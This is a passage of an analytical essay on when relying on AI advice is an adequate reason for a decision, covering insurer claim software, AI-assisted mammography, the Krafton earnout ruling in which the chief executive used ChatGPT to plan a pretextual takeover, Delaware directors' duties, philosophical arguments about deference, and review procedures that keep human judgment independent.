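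Van Terheyden also had less control than Karin over what happened next. Karin can refuse the ultrasound, and if she accepts, she and Dr Lind will soon know more. Van Terheyden had no say in the refusal of his claim, and nobody would look further unless he appealed. To appeal effectively, he needed to know what was wrong with the claim.

Financial incentives also matter. Cigna saves money when its software wrongly refuses a claim and the patient gives up. Some clinics earn more by ordering more tests, so a high score might benefit a clinic as much as a refusal benefits an insurer. But Karin can get a second opinion before she agrees to anything.

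Deference in the clinic is harder to defend when the AI rates a mammogram as low risk and the only radiologist to read it agrees quickly. The woman gets an all-clear, so she has no reason to ask for an explanation, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more. The trial is somewhat reassuring, because cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. Each woman's protection still depends on whether the radiologist examined her mammogram carefully.

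Deferring to software does little harm when it recommends that the insurer pay. SB 1120 doesn't stop software from approving care, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators can approve care without a doctor. A mistaken approval costs the insurer money, and the insurer may occasionally pay for treatment the patient didn't need, but she and her own doctor still decide on her treatment. An insurer could therefore let software approve routine claims and save its doctors' time for reading the files of patients it might refuse.

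## The Krafton chief executive and the duties of company directors

Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that software made decisions the company had promised its doctors would make. Changhan Kim, the chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, by contrast, already wanted to avoid a large payment to the people who had sold Krafton their studio when he asked ChatGPT how to do it. The sellers sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) ruled on 16 March in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* that Krafton had broken its contract with them.

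### A payout the chief executive regretted

In 2021 Krafton paid $500 million for Unknown Worlds, the studio that made the game Subnautica. It also promised an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million if the studio sold enough games before a deadline. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million over the studio's best four quarters, up to the cap.

The contract also left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of the business, including release dates. Krafton could dismiss them only for a few serious causes, such as a felony or intentional dishonesty.

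By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release an early version of Subnautica 2 in August. Krafton's finance staff forecast that a successful release would trigger a payout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Under the contract's formula, the lower payout implies revenue of about $131 million, so Krafton would owe the sellers more than the studio took in that year. Krafton's analysis valued the studio at about $93.5 million.

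Kim had led the purchase and thought Krafton had overpaid. He wrote that the contract was a bad deal and that he felt awful about being taken advantage of. He feared looking like a "pushover" and thought that doing so could even breach his duty as a director. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing the three men for cause would probably not remove the obligation to pay, and could expose the company to a lawsuit and damage its reputation.

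### ChatGPT's strategy

Kim asked ChatGPT, which similarly answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park that under this contract "we can only be dragged around". He kept asking ChatGPT, and at its suggestion set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the payout or take over the studio.

He also asked what Krafton should do if the negotiations failed. ChatGPT advised the company to keep telling the public that it cared most about quality and the fans' trust, and to stop people from seeing the dispute as a large corporation against a small studio. It also advised Krafton to take control of the publishing rights and the code. For the legal defence, it recommended writing memoranda interpreting the contract, logging all communications and seeking outside advice. Finally, it proposed combining legal and financial pressure with incentives, so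 that moderates at the studio would push for a compromise.

Krafton did most of this over the next month. It locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the online shop where the studio would have released the game. Krafton's legal department demanded that the founders resume leading the game's development, and staff collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects. On 12 June Krafton posted a message to fans on the studio's own website, falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to take charge of Subnautica 2. Kim had written that the message should secure the fans' support and "legal validation of our legitimacy", and had suggested that ChatGPT draft it.

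Will wrote that Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations, but a company's actions can match a plan without being based on it. Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy, had circulated a draft of an announcement for fans by 4 June, and the opinion gives no exact date for ChatGPT's strategy. Krafton's lawyers and publicists could have thought of these steps without AI.

The negotiations stalled. On 27 June Yoon told Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim answered, "Set a date." Krafton dismissed all three men on 1 July.

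### The reason in the letters and the reasons in court

The dismissal letters gave a single ground, the men's "intention to proceed with a premature release of Subnautica 2". Some Krafton executives had said in May that the game wasn't ready. But the company's creative director had favoured releasing it that year, and Park had told Kim that the current version wasn't in such bad shape. Another Krafton employee had written to a colleague that people seemed to be making excuses not to pay.

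Krafton gave the same ground when it answered the lawsuit in August. By September its lawyers were arguing that the game's readiness had "nothing to do with termination or operational control". They now said that the founders had secretly abandoned their jobs while Gill covered for them, and that all three men had downloaded confidential files, the founders more than 170,000 of them.

Krafton argued that this conduct was intentional dishonesty, which Will took to require a conscious aim to deceive. The founders had stepped back, but they had done so openly. Cleveland was spending about four hours a week on a film adaptation, and McGuire had moved to research on how games might benefit autistic children. Gill had recorded their pay cuts, from nearly $400,000 to $100,000 each, in Krafton's personnel system, and Krafton's chairman had suggested officially recognizing Cleveland's film project.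 Will called the downloads wrong but found that the men had made them to protect the studio's work from a takeover. They kept the files confidential and returned them.

She added that two rules about late reasons would have defeated Krafton anyway. Under the first, called "mend the hold", a party that ended a contract on one ground can't switch in court to another ground it knew of at the time. Like the Chenery rule for US agencies, this makes a decision-maker stick to the reason it gave. Krafton had known about the founders' new roles for weeks, if not longer, before it dismissed them.

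The other rule, on after-acquired evidence, is more generous to employers, because it can let them defend a dismissal with a reason they could not have had at the time. Suppose a company fires a manager out of spite and discovers a month later that he was embezzling. The company may rely on the embezzlement if it proves that it would have fired him for that alone. Will accepted that Krafton learned of the downloads only after 1 July, although Yoon had first testified that it knew by 27 June. But she didn't believe that Krafton would have fired the leaders of a $500 million acquisition over a data backup and an evasive remark to an IT administrator.

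### Where Kim's motive mattered

Krafton lost because it had no cause for dismissal that the contract recognized. Its motive alone would probably not have decided this part of the case. If Gill had been convicted of a felony, Krafton could probably have dismissed him for it, even if Kim was pleased to save the money. The motive mattered because it made Krafton's explanations hard to believe. Motive would be central under another clause, which barred Krafton from acting with the primary business purpose of depriving the sellers of their earnout, but Will left that question for a later phase of the case.

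The judge called the grounds that Krafton added in court pretextual. They were also post hoc rationalizations, because by her account they had played no part in the dismissals. She didn't have to rule on the original ground, which Krafton had stopped relying on. But she wrote in a footnote that the evidence cast doubt on the declaration by the studio's new board, which Krafton had appointed, that the game wasn't ready. She suggested that this was a pretext too.

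Kim had his reason for acting before he consulted ChatGPT. He had seen the forecast and complained about being a pushover, and when ChatGPT's first answer was unwelcome, he didn't defer to it. ChatGPT supplied means and wording for something he already wanted. The officials who cancelled the humanities grants, by contrast, had ChatGPT pick out many of the grants for them.

### Chats as evidence of motive

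Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, lawyers at Mayer Brown, point out in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the ruling sets no new legal standard for using AI. But they warn companies that chatbot conversations may lack the confidentiality that protects talks with a lawyer, and that the other side may obtain the chats and use them in court.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some relevant chats, including the one about whether Krafton could cancel the earnout. The court knew ChatGPT's answer because he had passed it on to Park in a workplace message. He had also shared the later strategy with Yoon.

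Dhanawade and colleagues write that the court relied on the chats to establish pretext, which somewhat overstates their importance. Will cited the strategy when she discussed Krafton's motive, but she also had Kim's complaints to Park, Park's warning, notes of a meeting about the payout and the finance team's forecasts. All of that evidence could have existed even if Kim had never used a chatbot. The chats made Kim's real reasons easier to prove, but Will could probably have found them anyway.

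A chat can also mislead a court. It shows what someone asked, which may differ from what he decided. A director who asks how to escape a contract may only want to know the options. ChatGPT, not Kim, came up with phrases such as "pressure and leverage package". The strategy was damaging because Kim passed it to a colleague and Krafton then did most of what it recommended.

Executives who read about the case may become more careful about hiding their motives. One could have an AI system draft a weekly memorandum about a game's supposed faults, starting months before he fires anyone. A court would find that harder to recognize as pretext than Krafton's change of story, because the stated reason would never change and the records would predate the decision.

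### The remedy and the settlement

Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill with control over the game's release and to restore his access to Steam. She didn't reinstate the founders, because the contract required only one of the three to remain in charge. She extended the earnout deadline by the 258 days Gill had been out of his job, to 15 September 2026, and let the sellers extend it by another six months. The court was to decide in a second phase whether Krafton owed damages.

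Krafton said it disagreed with the ruling and was evaluating its options, according to GosuGamers. Bloomberg Law's *Subnautica Developers Say Krafton Press Leak Defied Court Ruling* (2026) reports that the studio's side soon accused Krafton of defying the court by leaking a release date to the press. The game came out in May and sold four million copies within five days.

*크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026) reports that Krafton announced on 1 July that the two sides had settled and the sellers had withdrawn the lawsuit, but didn't disclose the terms. Gill said that he is leaving the studio and that all of its staff will receive bonuses, including people who joined after the sale, according to The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses after CEO who used ChatGPT* (2026). The damages phase won't take place, so no court will decide whether Krafton's primary purpose was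 to avoid the earnout. Apparently no higher court reviewed Will's ruling either.

### What directors owe their company

The sellers sued Krafton over a contract, and nobody in the case accused Kim of failing in his duties to Krafton, which Korean law presumably governs. But his worry that a pushover might breach those duties raises the question of what duties directors have. Delaware law on this question has wide influence because so many large American companies are incorporated there.

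Directors of a Delaware company owe it duties of loyalty and care. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, a court won't ask whether the decision was wise. A shareholder can overcome it by showing, for example, that most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. The directors then usually have to prove that the transaction was fair.

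The rule protects directors from claims by their own company and its shareholders. It doesn't excuse a company from its contracts, so it could not have helped Krafton against the sellers. If a shareholder of a Delaware company sued an executive who had behaved like Kim, the executive would say that he was trying to save the company $190 million. That could be true even if he was also trying to save face, and a shareholder would find it hard to show which reason he acted on.

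Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985) concerned directors who didn't inform themselves. Jerome Van Gorkom, the head of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, negotiated its sale at $55 a share, well above the market price. He proposed the figure himself, after asking an executive to work out whether a buyer could finance a purchase at that price. The calculation could not show whether the company was worth more, because Van Gorkom had supplied the price as an assumption.

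The board approved the sale after a two-hour meeting. Its members heard a twenty-minute talk from Van Gorkom, had no valuation study, and had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that they had been grossly negligent. It didn't say they needed an outside valuation or find that they had acted in bad faith.

The ruling alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware let companies adopt charters that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Many companies did so. Directors still have a duty to be informed, but one who carelessly follows AI advice may never have to pay damages.

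### Whether an AI system can be an expert

Directors can't check everything themselves. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects them when they rely in good faith on company records or on information from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the person was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

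The statute therefore allows directors, in some cases, to give an adviser's reliability as their reason for a decision. A director may approve a sale because a competent valuer says the price is fair, even if she could not have done the valuation herself. But the court said that directors are entitled to "good faith, not blind, reliance", and it rejected the Trans Union directors' defence under section 141(e) because Van Gorkom and his finance chief had given them nothing that counted as a proper report on the company's value.

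The obvious argument against treating an AI system as an expert is that software isn't a "person". Delaware's general definition of the word covers companies and individuals but doesn't mention software. Human experts also have licences and reputations to lose, and directors can ask them about conflicts of interest. An AI system's advice depends heavily on who writes the prompt. Kim asked for a strategy against the sellers and received one. An executive who wants a merger approved could ask for the case in favour and show the board only that.

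The opposing argument is that the law is meant to encourage directors to use good information, whatever its source. If a system has valued companies more accurately than investment banks over several years, it would be perverse to protect directors who follow the bank but not those who follow the system. Banks aren't neutral either, since many earn most of their fee only if the deal goes through. Directors can also ask people the wrong question, as Van Gorkom did.

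The literal argument about the word "person" seems right, but it may not matter much in practice. If a finance director runs an AI valuation, checks it and presents it to the board, the other directors are relying on a company officer, whom the statute covers. If a consulting firm uses AI in its report, the directors are relying on the firm. The case is harder when a director asks a public chatbot about a merger and votes based on its answer. No officer or adviser has vouched for that answer, and it would be hard to argue that the chatbot's maker gave the board an opinion on the merger.

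A director without the protection of section 141(e) hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. She can still argue that the chatbot was one of several ways she informed herself, and she can rely on the business judgment rule. An executive acting as an officer is in a different position, because that section mentions only directors. Even if it covered officers, it would be hard to apply to Kim's use of ChatGPT to plan a takeover.

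### What the minutes should show

Delaware has no special rule about how minutes should record AI advice, but its cases on human experts give some guidance. In Brehm v. Eisner (2000), a case about the severance package of former Disney president Michael Ovitz, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways to defeat a claim that directors relied on an expert. One is to show that they did not rely on the expert. A board that decides first and commissions an AI report afterwards should therefore get no protection from the report, even if it is good.

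Disney's directors eventually won, but in 2006 the court described what they should ideally have done. An expert would have helped prepare a spreadsheet showing what Ovitz could receive in each foreseeable situation. Someone who understood the spreadsheet would have explained it to the committee, which would have attached it to the minutes. A board could treat an AI analysis the same way.

Suppose a furniture company receives an offer of $40 million for a factory, and its finance director has an AI system value the site at $38 million. Minutes that record only that "the board considered an AI-assisted valuation and approved the sale" would show very little. Better minutes would identify the system, attach the finance director's question and the data she provided, and state how accurate the system's earlier valuations had been. They might also record that a director asked about the city's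 plan to allow housing on the land, that the valuation had not included the plan, and that the system raised its figure to $47 million once the plan was added. If the board then asked for a higher price, the minutes would contain a reason based on the facts of the sale and evidence that somebody had tested the advice.

Good minutes still prove less than they seem to, because someone writes them after the meeting, perhaps with an AI tool that makes the discussion sound more thoughtful than it was. The board that Krafton installed at Unknown Worlds passed a resolution stating that it had reviewed Subnautica 2 and agreed that the game wasn't ready, which made the decision look informed. Will doubted that it was, because she had testimony from people who had worked on the game and heard what Krafton's own publishing staff thought of it.

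A shareholder who suspects a board of rubber-stamping AI advice may never see an executive's private conversations with a chatbot. Under amendments that Delaware passed in 2025, shareholders who inspect a company's records before suing are normally limited to formal documents, such as minutes and the papers given to the board. The conversations would usually come out only if a court let the lawsuit go ahead and the executive had not deleted them.

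## Whether trusting a reliable adviser is a good enough reason

Delaware law lets a director approve a sale because a competent valuer called the price fair. Tom, the benefits officer who signs refusals because appeal tribunals rarely overturn the system's recommendations, could ask why he may not rely on the system in the same way. The reason he gives is the one he acted on. But even if it is good enough for him to act on, it may not be good enough to give the woman he refuses.

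### The argument for deferring

In the 1980s the legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out an influential account of when people should let someone else's decision settle a matter for them. On his view, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than working things out themselves would. The authority should base its directives on those reasons, and each directive then replaces the reasons instead of adding to them. Raz compared this to arbitration, where the parties can't count their original arguments again after the ruling, because the arbitrator has already taken them into account.

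Raz was mainly writing about governments and law, and a recommendation isn't an order, but much of his reasoning carries over to advice. Applied to Tom, it gives this argument:

1. An officer should decide claims in whatever way makes correct decisions most likely.
2. Following the system makes correct decisions more likely than weighing the evidence himself.
3. If he weighs the evidence anyway and overrules the system whenever he disagrees, he loses that advantage.
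4. So he should let the recommendation replace his own weighing, and the system's reliability is a good reason for his decision.

Tom wouldn't have to accept absurd recommendations. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones with the example of adding a long column of numbers. If exactly one number has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is obviously wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is off by thousands may look fine until someone redoes the sum. Similarly, Tom wouldn't need to reopen the evidence to reject a recommendation based on a different claimant's file.

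People often rely on experts in this way. Rosa, who read the file, never watched the claimant walk. She believed the physiotherapist because physiotherapists are usually right about such things, so a rule against relying on an adviser's reliability would exclude her reason too. But Tom trusted the system about the entire decision. Rosa trusted the physiotherapist about a fact, which the claimant can dispute, and then judged for herself what it meant for the claim.

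Raz's account also raises a problem for Tom, because a system's recommendations could be reliable without being based on the reasons that are supposed to decide the claim. The system might predict eligibility accurately from postcodes, for example, even though a postcode is no reason to refuse anyone a disability benefit.

### The argument against

Tom's critics can accept that he was right to sign and still object to what he tells the claimant:

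1. An officer who refuses a claim owes the claimant a reason that shows why refusal is right in her case.
2. The system's reliability is evidence that such a reason exists, but it doesn't reveal what the reason is.
3. So an officer who knows only that the system is reliable can't give the claimant what he owes her.

The second premise draws support from work on moral testimony, which means accepting a moral view on someone's word. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills discussed a woman who takes a trustworthy friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Hills allowed that the woman may know it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Hills treated understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining the conclusion in one's own words and working out what follows when the details change. Without these abilities, the woman can do the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right, and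 she can't justify it to anyone else.

Tom lacks these abilities. He couldn't say what should happen to the claim if the physiotherapist had written 150 metres instead of half a kilometre. Simon read the system's paragraph before signing, so he can repeat an explanation, but he may have accepted that on trust too.

Hills was writing about moral questions, and whether someone can walk 200 metres is not a moral question. Her argument has more force when an officer must decide whether a hardship is "exceptional" or a parent acted "reasonably". Understanding is also partly a benefit to the officer who has it, and it does little for a claimant whom that officer wrongly refuses.

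The first premise is about respect. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit. When the person asks why, the official explains only how she got her job, which laws govern it and how she guards against bias. Her answer may be true, but it doesn't show the person the respect of telling them why the state acted against them. They think that information about an algorithm's design and accuracy falls short in the same way.

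Sarid and Ben-Zvi consider the reply that accuracy gives an agency a second-order reason, Raz's term for a reason to act, or not to act, on other reasons. They accept that such a reason can be enough when the facts don't favour either option and the agency has to choose. But a system that recommends refusal is supposed to have found facts that favour refusal, and the claimant never hears them. This complaint is fair against Tom, who could have found the facts by opening the file, but weaker when no human could have found them. Sarid and Ben-Zvi themselves describe the missing reasons as a drawback that greater accuracy may outweigh.

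Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that trusting an adviser can make it harder to hold someone responsible. In their example, a hiring manager named Herbert rejects April, a Black applicant, because an accredited system ranked her low. The system is biased, but Herbert has no reason to suspect it, so he can't know that he is discriminating against her. He isn't directly responsible for the discrimination, because people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. An explanation that cited April's postcode and her historically Black college could have alerted him to the bias.

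They then suppose that Herbert had already placed April in his top three for her experience, grades and languages. The system may have ranked her lower because it is biased, or because it detected that people with those qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that whatever he decides is arbitrary. In a footnote, they concede that the system's known track record can reduce the problem. They add that the person's own record may be just as good, and that it is hard to establish a record for tasks like choosing the best applicant.

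### A thousand claims

Suppose Tom's office does have a record, because it had the system and Rosa separately decide 1,000 old claims whose right answer, yes or no, later became clear. The system was right on 950 and Rosa on 850. They disagreed on 160.

| | Rosa right | Rosa wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 820 | 130 |
| System wrong | 30 | 20 |

Rosa makes 150 errors if she uses her own judgment and 50 if she always defers. Anyone who insists that she use her own judgment has to justify that to the extra hundred people who would get the wrong decision.

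If Rosa knows only that she and the system disagree, the system has an 81 percent chance of being right, so it isn't arbitrary for her to defer. The figures also count against another claim by Baum and colleagues, that a system is pointless when it agrees with the person using it. Rosa alone is right 85 percent of the time, but when she and the system agree, they are right in 820 of 840 claims, or nearly 98 percent. She could spend less time on those claims and more on the 160 where they disagree.

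But if the office always defers, all 1,000 people get the same reason, that the system is right 95 percent of the time. The system is wrong about 50 of them, and Rosa would have decided 30 of those cases correctly. Those 30 people can complain that someone in the office had the right answer and was told to ignore it. The other 20, whose cases Rosa also got wrong, are worse off still. They may be the only ones who know what the mistake is, and the stated reason doesn't help them find it in the file.

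A system that is accurate on average can also work badly for one group. Suppose 100 of the claimants have conditions that vary from day to day. The system is right about 60 of them and Rosa about 80, and the 30 people whom only Rosa judged correctly are all in this group. She should then decide those 100 claims herself and defer to the system on the other 900, which would reduce the errors from 50 to 30. Raz's account supports this, because it treats an authority as legitimate only over matters on which following it helps. The system's 95 percent accuracy across all the claims is therefore a poor reason for refusing someone whose condition varies.

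The office could discover this only because Rosa had decided every claim herself. If all the officers defer, the office can no longer compare their own judgments with the adviser's to learn when deferring is safe.

Someone also has to say what the system is reliable at. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, describes a hiring manager who wants to find a competent person and treat applicants fairly. She uses a résumé filter and hires someone good, but the filter may have screened out applicants unfairly. If it did, her decision serves one of her commitments and violates the other. Tom's evidence has a similar gap, because the fact that tribunals rarely overturn the system doesn't quite show that it is right.

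### The reply that people are opaque too

Defenders of deference can answer with the equal-opacity argument, on which Rosa's reasons are no more trustworthy than Tom's. In the choice blindness experiments, people sincerely explained choices they hadn't made. We accept people's reasons anyway, the argument goes, so it would be a double standard to ask more of machines.

*Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that AI should meet the same legal standard as human officials. When an official refuses a permit, the law requires her to give the legal basis for the decision, not an account of what happened in her brain. The paper suggests having a person and a machine each draft a decision, then letting a senior official sign the more convincing draft without knowing which of them wrote it. It limits this proposal to routine written cases with many precedents. It also admits that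 the reasons officials give now may not be good enough to serve as the standard.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, answers that the commitment people make by giving a reason can change what they do next, partly because others criticize them if they ignore it. Even a confabulated reason can become real in this way. In follow-up experiments, people who had explained why they chose the wrong photograph later picked that face when they saw the same pair again. In another, people defended political opinions that the experimenters had falsely attributed to them. Many still held those opinions a week later, especially those who had given reasons. (The Argentine voters described earlier did not change their voting intentions, so the effect isn't universal.)

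A program that explains another program's output, by contrast, does not affect what the other program does next. If it attributes a prediction about reoffending to age when the prediction was based on ethnicity, the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. Peters was writing about such systems. An office can now instruct a language model to follow the reasons in its earlier decisions, so the difference may be smaller than it was in 2022.

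Peters's point may help someone who merely repeats an AI's reasons, depending on what he does when the AI departs from them. Simon's letter says that the claimant walks half a kilometre. In his next file, a man walks 600 metres and the system recommends paying him. If Simon treats the stated reason as binding, he has to find out what is different about this man, who may need an hour's rest after walking that far. If he signs without checking, the reason he gave had no effect beyond the first letter.

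Committing to a reason can also make Simon's later decisions worse. If the system's paragraph didn't reflect why it recommended refusal, and he applies it consistently to later claims, he will be using a misleading explanation as a rule.

People seldom accuse one another of inconsistency, and Peters takes this as a sign that their stated reasons usually do guide them. That inference is weak in a benefits office, where each claimant sees only her own letter and someone would have to compare letters to notice an inconsistency.

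Peters also argues that experts often can't explain their quick judgments, even to themselves, but that many of these judgments began as explicit reasoning that training turned into habit. Rosa may no longer be able to say why a medical report looks odd to her, but her suspicion may still rest on reasons that someone once taught her. Peters acknowledges that prejudices become habits in the same way. The argument helps Simon less, because an officer who has deferred since his first day hasn't formed habits of judgment from reasoning.

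### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the system

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that trying to explain AI systems is mostly a mistake. Explaining a system's output means identifying what led the system to produce it, and the available tools usually fail at that. People affected by a decision need a justification, a set of considerations that show the decision is acceptable. They think we can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain how it works.

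Their example is a patient whom an algorithm places low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would compare his need, his chances of surviving surgery and the years he might gain with those of other patients, and it would rule out considerations such as race. They want people, not software, to do this moral reasoning. Transparency couldn't replace that reasoning. If a perfectly transparent algorithm marked patients down for driving red sports cars, people who understood it would trust it less.

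Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal, in which judges assess the trial judge's stated reasons without investigating her motives. They make an exception, in a footnote, for extreme cases such as a bribe. They accept that a justification may come after the decision, because it is meant to show that the decision was acceptable rather than to report why anyone made it.

Simon's Monday paragraph could therefore count as a justification, as long as its facts are right and he doesn't present it as the reason he made the decision. That standard is reasonable if the only question is whether the claimant should have received the benefit, but it is less reassuring when the evidence points both ways. Suppose she walks 250 metres on good days and 100 on bad ones. An officer could write a respectable justification for either paying or refusing her, so one he writes afterwards will fit whatever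 the system recommended. Writing it limits what he can decide only if he has to apply the same reasoning to the next claimant whose condition varies, which is why Peters's point about commitment matters here.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) defends explanations by appealing to results, which are usually cited in favour of deference. The decisions people make with a system can be less accurate than the system itself. In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time. They kept their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements with the AI, and so scored 53.9 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for people without help.

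If Rosa did that in the 1,000 claims, with no way of telling which disagreements she was right about, the office would make about 122 errors instead of 50. But the office could prevent the extra errors by forbidding her to overrule the system, so they don't show that she needs explanations. Buijsman admits that common explanation tools have barely improved people's performance. He relies on a few studies in which explanations made an answer easier to check, and on the value of reasons for contesting decisions and correcting systems over time. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, the argument from results no longer counts against it. The claimant could still complain that nobody gave her a reason she could answer, because that complaint doesn't depend on how many decisions were correct.

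### Which duties a record of reliability can satisfy

| Duty | Is the adviser's reliability enough? |
|---|---|
| To take reasonable care to decide correctly | Yes, if the evidence is recent and covers cases like this one |
| To say honestly why one decided | Yes, if the person admits to deferring |
| To give reasons that the affected person can answer | Only partly |
| To apply a test laid down by law | Usually only if the law allows reliance on the system |
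| To consider the case oneself | No, however accurate the adviser is |

Directors who rely on a valuer and radiologists who recall a patient because of a high score mainly have a duty of care, so good evidence that the adviser is reliable can be enough to satisfy it. Tom's reason only partly satisfies the duty to give a claimant something she can answer, because she would have to dispute statistics that the office holds.

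What an official must explain when she applies a legal test depends on the wording of the law. Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare two bail laws. The first requires her to assess how dangerous a person is, so she has to explain how the algorithm's score helped her assess that particular person. The second requires her to use the algorithm, so she can simply explain that she did. Lawmakers who want officials to defer to the algorithm can say so openly in the law, and voters can then object.

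The law requires judges, the Australian minister who had to read the representations himself, and Californian insurers' doctors to consider the case personally. An adviser can't fulfil that duty for them, even if it is more accurate. These duties fit a condition Raz later added, that authority has no place where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly.

### When the system is better than its reviewers

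Suppose a new version of the system is right in 990 of the 1,000 claims, while Rosa is still right in 850. If she catches half of its ten errors, she is right in only five of the 150 claims on which they disagree. Reasonable care would then normally require her to defer unless she sees a clear mistake or has information the system lacks, and she would owe an explanation if she overruled it on a hunch.

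She would still have a duty to consider each case herself, but meeting it would do more harm, because 140 more people would get the wrong decision if she always acted on her own view. Lawmakers might reasonably drop the duty for routine claims and keep it for trials, where people are entitled to a hearing as well as a correct result. That would be more honest than keeping the duty in law while officers approve whatever the AI recommends without considering the case.

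Better systems also make people less watchful. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with an AI's help. Those given an 85 percent accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those given a 75 percent accurate one. In another study he cites, people who had seen only a chatbot's answers kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. So Tom's reason can become false without his noticing, unless someone keeps testing the system.

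Testing a system is easiest when later events reveal the right answer, as they often do with cancer. No later event shows whether an officer was right to decide that a hardship isn't exceptional. The system's record on such questions mostly shows how often human reviewers agreed with it, and once it judges better than they do, their disagreement may be their mistake. Claims that it has outperformed people are therefore hardest to verify on the questions of judgment where Hills's objection to deference is strongest.

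## Ways of working that leave the person with reasons of their own

The benefits office found out where its system was weak because Rosa had decided 1,000 old claims without seeing the system's answers. Any reasons she had for those decisions can't have come from the system. The office could make officers decide new claims the same way, or it could change what the AI shows them, what they have to write, or which records it keeps.

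### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

When Rosa opens the file, the software hides the recommendation. She enters a decision and a short note: "Refuse. Physio says she walks 500 metres to the shops. Doctor mentions pain but gives no distance." The software locks the note, records the time and only then shows her the recommendation. If she changes her mind, she adds a line to explain why.

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance of advice. In an influential 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had people ask for the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or commit to an answer before seeing it. People accepted wrong advice less often than they did with ordinary explanations, but, as *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) points out, their overall performance was no better. They also tended to find the most effective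 steps frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Forcing people to reflect doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three different steps meant to force reflection failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

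A stricter procedure never lets the officer revise her answer. In the version Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined in *Beyond AI advice*, a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers took ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They paired up people who had decided without AI and calculated what the procedure would have produced.

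The procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The difference came from how disagreements ended. The table shows the percentage that ended in the right answer.

| Disagreement | Same person decides after seeing the AI's advice | Second person decides without advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34 | 71 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80 | 47 |

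People who see advice that contradicts their own answer mostly keep their answer. That helps when the AI is wrong, but the AI was right 77 percent of the time, so people who had not already chosen an answer did better overall.

Berger and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't study reasons, but their procedure is useful to anyone who owes an explanation. When there are only two options, the final decision always matches an answer someone reached without AI, because either the first officer agreed with the system or the second officer settled the matter. The second officer can write the letter from her own notes, provided the office hid the system's answer from her too.

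The procedure needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. It also relies on people who are good at the job. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right only 51.1 percent of the time, and there the procedure did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons. An officer with sixty files to clear may also write "Refuse, see file" on every one, so a reviewer could learn little more than when each decision was made.

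### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

An AI system can also provide evidence and leave the conclusion to the officer. The computer scientist Tim Miller called this approach evaluative AI when he set it out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The tool may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The person picks an option and asks for the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any others she takes seriously.

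Rosa might start with the possibility that the claimant can walk 200 metres. The tool finds the physiotherapist's report, which supports this, and the doctor's letter and a note of a phone call, which count against it. In the call, the claimant said she stops four times on the way. The tool doesn't settle whether walking with four stops counts as walking 200 metres unaided, so Rosa has to decide that herself.

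Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls AI tools "pre-conclusive" when people use them while reasoning but reach the conclusion themselves. He contrasts them with systems that "recommend and defend". His paper sets out design principles but doesn't test them.

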